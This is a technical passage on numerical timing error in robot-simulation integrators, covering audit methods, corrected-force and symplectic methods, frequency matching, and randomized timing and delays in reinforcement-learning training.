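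A direct comparison of two runs from the same starting states also detected all fifteen faults. With added measurement noise, it still detected all fifteen, while the invariant check detected twelve. The direct comparison couldn't identify which physical relation had failed, so the two methods complement each other. Step-halving is a direct comparison of this kind.

Invariants can reveal a timing fault in which parts of the same observation come from different moments. In Gymnasium's Reacher, the reported fingertip position differed by about 6 × 10⁻⁹ from the position calculated from the joint angles. The program read the angles after the update but took the fingertip position from an earlier stage of the same step. Recalculating the position after each step removed the discrepancy.

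### Testing in a different simulator

Running a policy in a second simulator can reveal faults that the original simulator and its small-step replay share. But switching simulators changes many things at once, so it rarely identifies the cause.

In an early example, *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) trained policies on versions of the same task in different physics engines and tested each policy in the others, using 100 random seeds per combination. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, policies trained in the Bullet engine with one learning method scored 195 in Bullet but 13 in another engine, ODE. Policies trained in ODE scored 195 in ODE and 118 in OpenAI Gym's version. On a similar pendulum task, policies trained in Bullet with another method scored 182 in Bullet but 2.4 in MuJoCo, while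 those trained in MuJoCo scored 199 in MuJoCo and 112 in Bullet. The engines had separate implementations of each task, so these losses can't be attributed to the integrators.

Singh used an independent simulator to audit a learned one, a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and commands. He trained policies in three learned simulators rebuilt from the published method and data, then ran the policies in his MuJoCo model. The robot fell in every MuJoCo episode, although the learned simulators had predicted almost no falls. The recording used to train the simulators contained no falls, and the failed policies moved 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the developers' own policy did.

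Singh also made 18 versions of the published simulator by training it further on data from MuJoCo. All 18 predicted the robot's next state in recorded motion more accurately than the original did, yet 13 produced policies that failed to make the robot walk. The audit involved no physical robot. The main fault it found was in what the network had learned, so a smaller integration step wouldn't have corrected it.

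## Reducing the timing error and the dependence on it

If an audit shows that a plan depends on timing error, the engineer can make the simulated motion more accurate or change the task so that an error of a few milliseconds doesn't matter. Better accuracy requires more computing time, derivatives of the force, or model tuning. Changing the task usually lowers the score or requires extra training.

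### Smaller steps

Halving the time step doubles the work and quarters a second-order timing error, so reducing that error a hundredfold takes ten times the work. First-order errors, such as those from implicit damping or a thrown ball's flight time, only halve, so the same reduction takes a hundred times the work.

Adjusting the starting velocity removes one first-order error with almost no extra computation. Semi-implicit Euler made the earlier pendulum lead by 60 ms after 10 seconds because the method's positions and velocities are half a step apart. If the user starts the run with velocity v − (h/2)a instead of v, where a is the starting acceleration, semi-implicit Euler produces exactly the same positions as Verlet, whose lead was 0.2 ms. This works only if the inertia is constant and the forces depend only on position.

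### A corrected force

Scuro and Chin analyse a second-order method that reduces the timing error much more cheaply than smaller steps do. It is Verlet with one extra term in the force, which Takahashi and Imada first derived for calculations in quantum statistics. If a(x) is the acceleration at position x and a′(x) its derivative, the program replaces a(x) with

a(x) + (h²/12)·a′(x)·a(x)

For a spring, a(x) = −ω²x, so the extra term reduces the stiffness by a fraction (hω)²/12. Plain Verlet already simulates a spring whose stiffness is too low by that fraction and whose mass is too low by twice that fraction. With the extra term, both are too low by the same fraction, so the frequency, which depends only on their ratio, is almost right. The remaining relative error in the frequency is −(hω)⁴/720, so the spring oscillates very slightly too slowly.

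The table applies these formulas to a 5 Hz vibration after 10 seconds.

| Method | Work | Timing error |
|---|---|---|
| Verlet, 10 ms step | 1 | 41 ms early |
| Verlet, 5 ms step | 2 | 10 ms early |
| Verlet, 2.5 ms step | 4 | 2.6 ms early |
| Takahashi–Imada, 10 ms step | about 2 | 0.14 ms late |

At the 10 ms step, hω is 0.314 and the corrected method's error is about 300 times smaller than Verlet's, so Verlet would need steps about 17 times shorter to match it. Hairer and colleagues compared the two methods on a spring at equal work, and the corrected method was more accurate at every step size at which it was stable.

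Scuro and Chin also tune a family of fourth-order methods in the same way. The best of these has a frequency error of about 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ (hω)⁶ on a spring, which in the example produces a timing error of about 7 nanoseconds after 10 seconds. They knew of no method in this family that keeps the extra accuracy for general forces.

These methods assume constant inertia and smooth forces that come from a potential. They therefore don't apply directly to an articulated robot, and they don't fix event rounding, which needs time-of-impact correction.

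### Correctors

The corrected force reduces the timing error but not the variation in energy. At hω = 0.314, the timing error is 300 times smaller than with plain Verlet, but the spring's energy varies by about 3.4% within each cycle, compared with 2.5% for plain Verlet.

A symplectic corrector removes most of this variation. It is a small change of coordinates that converts the state the integrator advances into a more accurate one. In principle, the program would convert the state after every step and convert it back before the next. These two conversions cancel, so it only needs to convert the starting state and any state that it reads out. For the Takahashi–Imada method, the readout formulas of Hairer and colleagues become

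x̂ = x + (h²/12)·a(x)  
v̂ + (h²/12)·a′(x)·v̂ = v

where the program solves the second line for v̂. In the example, this reduces the position by 0.8% and increases the velocity by 0.8%, and the energy variation falls below one part in a million. A score or a policy that uses the state needs the converted values too.

A corrector alone can't fix the frequency, because changing coordinates doesn't change how many steps a cycle takes. That is why the blue shift remained when Tsuchida transformed the states of his simulated water molecules.

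For a pendulum, converting the starting state also affects the timing. With the corrected force but no conversion, the earlier 1 Hz pendulum, released at rest from 90° and simulated with a 10 ms step, is still 7.5 ms early after 100 seconds, compared with 11.3 ms for Verlet. Skipping the conversion is equivalent to starting with slightly too little energy, and a pendulum with less energy swings faster. With the conversion, only an error of order h⁴ remains, which for a 1 Hz spring would be about 2 microseconds over the same 100 seconds.

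Chin shows that the corrected force also helps with planetary orbits. Verlet's error has two leading terms, which turn the ellipse in opposite directions. The corrected force gives them equal strength, so their effects cancel over each orbit. He checked the calculation with two methods that each contain only one of the terms, and the measured turns agreed with the predicted ones to within 4 parts in 100,000.

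### The simplified method can drift

Many simulators don't supply derivatives of the force. The simplified Takahashi–Imada method avoids them by evaluating the ordinary force at a slightly shifted position:

a(x + (h²/12)·a(x))

This method is identical to the full method on a single spring, so a test there can't reveal the difference. But it is the non-symplectic method that Hairer and colleagues warn about, and its energy can drift when there are several moving coordinates.

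Energy can drift steadily even in a system with one coordinate, as it did in a simulation of a lopsided pendulum that kept turning over in the same direction. In a chaotic system with two coordinates, the energy error usually followed the random walk described earlier, but in one of 100 runs it grew steadily for about 947,000 steps.

The drift is slow because it is proportional to h⁴. In a simulated cluster of nine particles, ordinary energy fluctuations hid it completely. The simplified method may therefore suit short runs. Over a long run, the drift adds to the timing error, and an optimizer that can keep a joint spinning one way might benefit from the drift itself.

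### Very accurate non-symplectic methods

Another approach gives up the symplectic guarantee and makes every error extremely small. Rein and Spiegel (2014) do this with *IAS15*, a 15th-order integrator for planetary motion. In each step, it evaluates the force at eight unevenly spaced moments and refines the result until it stops changing, usually after two passes. Rein and Spiegel compare how errors grow over time when two bodies orbit each other.

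| Source of error | Energy error | Phase error |
|---|---|---|
| Verlet | Probably bounded | Proportional to t |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta | Proportional to t | Proportional to t² |
| IAS15 | Proportional to t | Proportional to t² |
| Random rounding, any integrator | Proportional to √t | Proportional to t^1.5 |
| Biased rounding | Proportional to t | Proportional to t² |

Rein and Spiegel point out that the table leaves out the constants, so it can't be used to tell which error is largest. Verlet should beat IAS15 in any sufficiently long run if only growth rates matter, but the constant for IAS15 is so small that rounding dominates. When they simulated the outer planets for a billion Jupiter orbits, the energy error grew only as the square root of time, as expected from random rounding. In a shorter test of 50 Jupiter orbits forwards and 50 back, IAS15 had a smaller phase error than a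 standard second-order symplectic integrator at every step size.

IAS15 achieves this with about 100 steps per orbit, or roughly 1,600 force evaluations. Verlet would need about 128,000 steps per cycle just to get a spring's frequency right to one part in ten billion. Very small steps also add rounding errors. When Rein and Spiegel cut the step of another symplectic integrator from 1 day to 0.1 days, its energy error grew more than a hundred times faster.

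IAS15 also accepts forces that depend on velocity, such as damping. But it assumes the force changes smoothly within a step, which isn't true when a foot hits the floor. For a robot, such a method is therefore most useful for reference runs of motion without contact.

### Frequency matching

If the frequency of a vibration is known, the engineer can correct its timing without changing the integrator. By the earlier formula for Verlet, the numerical frequency equals the true frequency ω if the simulated spring has the frequency

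Ω = (2/h)·sin(hω/2)

For a 5 Hz vibration and a 10 ms step, Ω is 4.979 Hz, which requires a spring 0.82% softer than the real one. The simulated spring then vibrates at exactly 5 Hz, with no extra computation per step. The Takahashi–Imada term makes nearly the same adjustment automatically, because the softening it applies is the first term in the expansion of this formula.

Matching has side effects. The softer spring sags 0.82% further under a constant load. Softening every spring in the model to correct a 5 Hz vibration would make a 1 Hz vibration about 39 ms late after 10 seconds, instead of 1.6 ms early. Weakening gravity to match a pendulum's small swings makes the timing of large swings worse. The pendulum released from 170° was already 3.5 ms late after 100 seconds, and weaker gravity would make it about 20 ms late.

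The matched stiffness is also correct for only one time step. If the engineer halves the step without recalculating the stiffness, the 5 Hz vibration is about 31 ms late after 10 seconds. In an audit, this looks like a large integration error at the original step, even though the timing there was correct.

Engineers often match frequencies without meaning to. If they run a model at the time step they plan to use and adjust its stiffness until its motion agrees with recordings of a real machine, the fitted stiffness compensates for the timing error. The simulated timing is then right at the frequency and amplitude of the recording, but not necessarily at others. To audit such a model, they should refit it at the smaller step or compare both runs with new recordings.

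### Wider margins and fresh observations

The easiest way to protect a pass-or-fail task is to make the simulated test stricter than the real one. In the pen example from the previous section, the mark must land within 0.5 cm of a line, and the pen crosses the line at about 75 cm per second. With a 2.5 ms step, the timing error after 12 seconds is about 2 ms, which moves the mark by about 0.15 cm. If the simulator accepts only marks within 0.35 cm, every accepted plan also passes in the exact solution.

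At a 10 ms step this doesn't work, because the timing error moves the mark by more than 2 cm. The engineer would have to reduce the error first or choose a less sensitive moment, such as the end of the swing.

For a task with several critical moments, the optimizer can score each plan under small shifts in event time and rank the plan by its lowest score. This favors plans that tolerate early and late events, though they may score slightly lower when the timing is perfect.

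Feedback also reduces the dependence, because it lets the controller act on the phase it observes, but the observations have to be recent. *Homeward* (2026) reports that in simulated tests, robot policies that acted on observations 0.25 seconds old, without retraining, had success rates 15 to 48 percentage points lower. One reason was that the policies planned from positions the robot had already left, and so repeated movements. At a 10 ms step, the integrator makes a 5 Hz vibration run only about 1 ms ahead over 0.25 seconds, so the delay matters much more than the integrator's timing error. The last observation should therefore be as close in time to the critical action as the hardware allows.

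### Randomized timing

Training with varied timing discourages a policy from relying on one exact schedule. The timing should vary between episodes but stay fixed within each one. Suppose the program chooses a time step between 5 and 10 ms once per episode. After 10 seconds, a 5 Hz vibration is 10 to 41 ms early, depending on the episode, so no fixed schedule fits every episode. If the program instead chooses a new step at every update, the variations average out and the vibration is about 26 ms early every time, which a policy can learn as easily as the lead from a constant step. Varying the step during an episode can also feed energy into a vibration.

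The simulated vibration runs ahead in all these cases, so training should also include episodes in which it runs slow. Varying the stiffness by 1% either way between episodes shifts the vibration up to 50 ms earlier or later after 10 seconds.

The clearest recent evidence comes from *When Will You Hand It Over?* (Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues, 2026), which trained a simulated humanoid robot to take a parcel from a giver controlled by a second learned policy. During training the giver always started immediately, so the receiver learned to meet the parcel at a particular time and place. Delaying the giver by one second cut success from 95% to 6% in one training run and from 87% to 33.5% in another. The receiver relied on this timing even though it could observe the giver's hand and the parcel throughout.

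They then continued training with a hidden start delay of up to one second, drawn once per episode, and compared it with the same amount of extra training without delays.

| Giver | Before | Extra training, no delays | Extra training, random delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned partner, no delay | 95.0 / 87.0% | 97.5 / 91.5% | 95.5 / 93.0% |
| Learned partner, 1 s delay | 6.0 / 33.5% | 28.0 / 33.5% | 93.5 / 89.0% |
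| Unfamiliar scripted partners | 30.5 / 30.5% | 35.0 / 41.0% | 80.5 / 80.0% |

Each cell gives the results of the two training runs. The improvement also held for partners whose start was delayed longer than any in training. These delays are far longer than a typical timing error from integration, and the experiment didn't vary the time step. The experiment shows that per-episode randomization can remove a learned dependence on timing, but it doesn't show how well randomization works against slow phase drift.

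Randomization can also reduce performance under normal timing. Wang, Clark and Song (2026), in *Chronos Policy*, trained a robot policy to pick objects from a moving conveyor. Randomizing the timing of observations and actions during training raised average success under disturbed timing from 6.3% to 26.9%, but lowered success under normal timing from 73.1% to 53.6%. When they also gave the policy the time of each observation and action, success under normal timing rose to 82.0%. With action delays of up to 200 ms, it was still 76.4%.

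An earlier experiment with a real model car also found that giving the policy the current delay as an input helps. *Sim2Real Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic State Transition Delays* (Sandha, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) compared policies trained on random delays with policies that also received this input. With a delay of 100 ms, the policies without the input completed 7 of 24 laps and those with it completed 13. At 20 ms, both completed 20.

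This approach is hard to apply to integration error. A robot can measure its own delays, but a policy that took the simulator's time step as an input would need an input of zero on the real machine, a value that never occurred in training.

Robotics projects already randomize actuator delays for other reasons. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) lists actuator delay and joint friction as the two essential variations for moving a walking policy to a real robot. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) draws a delay of 0 to 10 ms at each reset, as recommended here, whereas *Efficiently Learning Robust Torque-based Locomotion Through Reinforcement with Model-Based Supervision* (2026) draws a new delay at every control step.

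Randomizing delays over a wide range can make training difficult. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) notes that randomization usually requires more training data and has to cover the delays that occur in practice. *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery* (2025) reports that training was hard with random delays in every simulated environment. Using a constant one-step delay in half of the environments instead made training faster and was enough to prevent jitter on the robot.

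### Stating a safety claim

A claim that timing error can't change a result needs three numbers: the longest run it covers, the largest timing error in that time, and the margin by which the plan passes. For the pen, the claim could read:

> When simulated with Verlet at a 2.5 ms step, the pen is at most 2 ms early for drops within 12.1 seconds. Any plan that places the mark within 0.35 cm of the line in the simulator places it within 0.5 cm of the line in the exact solution of the same equations.

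The claim should also include its assumptions, which here are an undamped 4 Hz vibration and no contact before the drop. It covers only integration error, so the plan may still fail on a physical rod.

The three numbers depend on each other. If a task can tolerate a timing error of τ, a spring simulation is safe for up to

T = 24τ/(hω)²

The tolerance is 0.5 cm on either side of the line, and the pen covers that distance in 6.6 ms. A plan aimed exactly at the line is therefore safe for about 2.5 seconds at a 10 ms step, 10 seconds at 5 ms and 40 seconds at 2.5 ms. If the plan already uses half the tolerance, these times halve.

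This calculation is possible because the constant in the spring's error formula, 1/24, is known. For most other systems, the constant in the theorem on linear growth is unknown. The engineer then knows that halving the step quarters the bound, but not how many milliseconds of timing error the bound allows, what margin is enough or how long a run is safe. The theorem also holds only for small enough steps, and it gives no threshold.

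Comparing runs at h, h/2 and h/4 gives an estimate of the timing error, but it turns a proof into a measurement.

| What is known about the constant | What the engineer can claim |
|---|---|
| A formula gives it | A limit in milliseconds for every run the formula covers |
| Step-halving gives an estimate | A measured error for the trajectories and run lengths tested |
| Nothing | Only how the bound changes with the step and run length |

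A constant measured on one plan may not hold for the next, because an optimizer can choose a trajectory with a larger constant. The engineer should therefore search for the largest timing error among the allowed plans and add a safety factor. Extending the claim to longer runs requires an assumption about how the error grows. If the error is 2 ms after 10 seconds, linear growth gives 8 ms after 40 seconds, while growth with the square of time gives 32 ms. The second assumption is safer for an integrator that isn't symplectic on the model being simulated.
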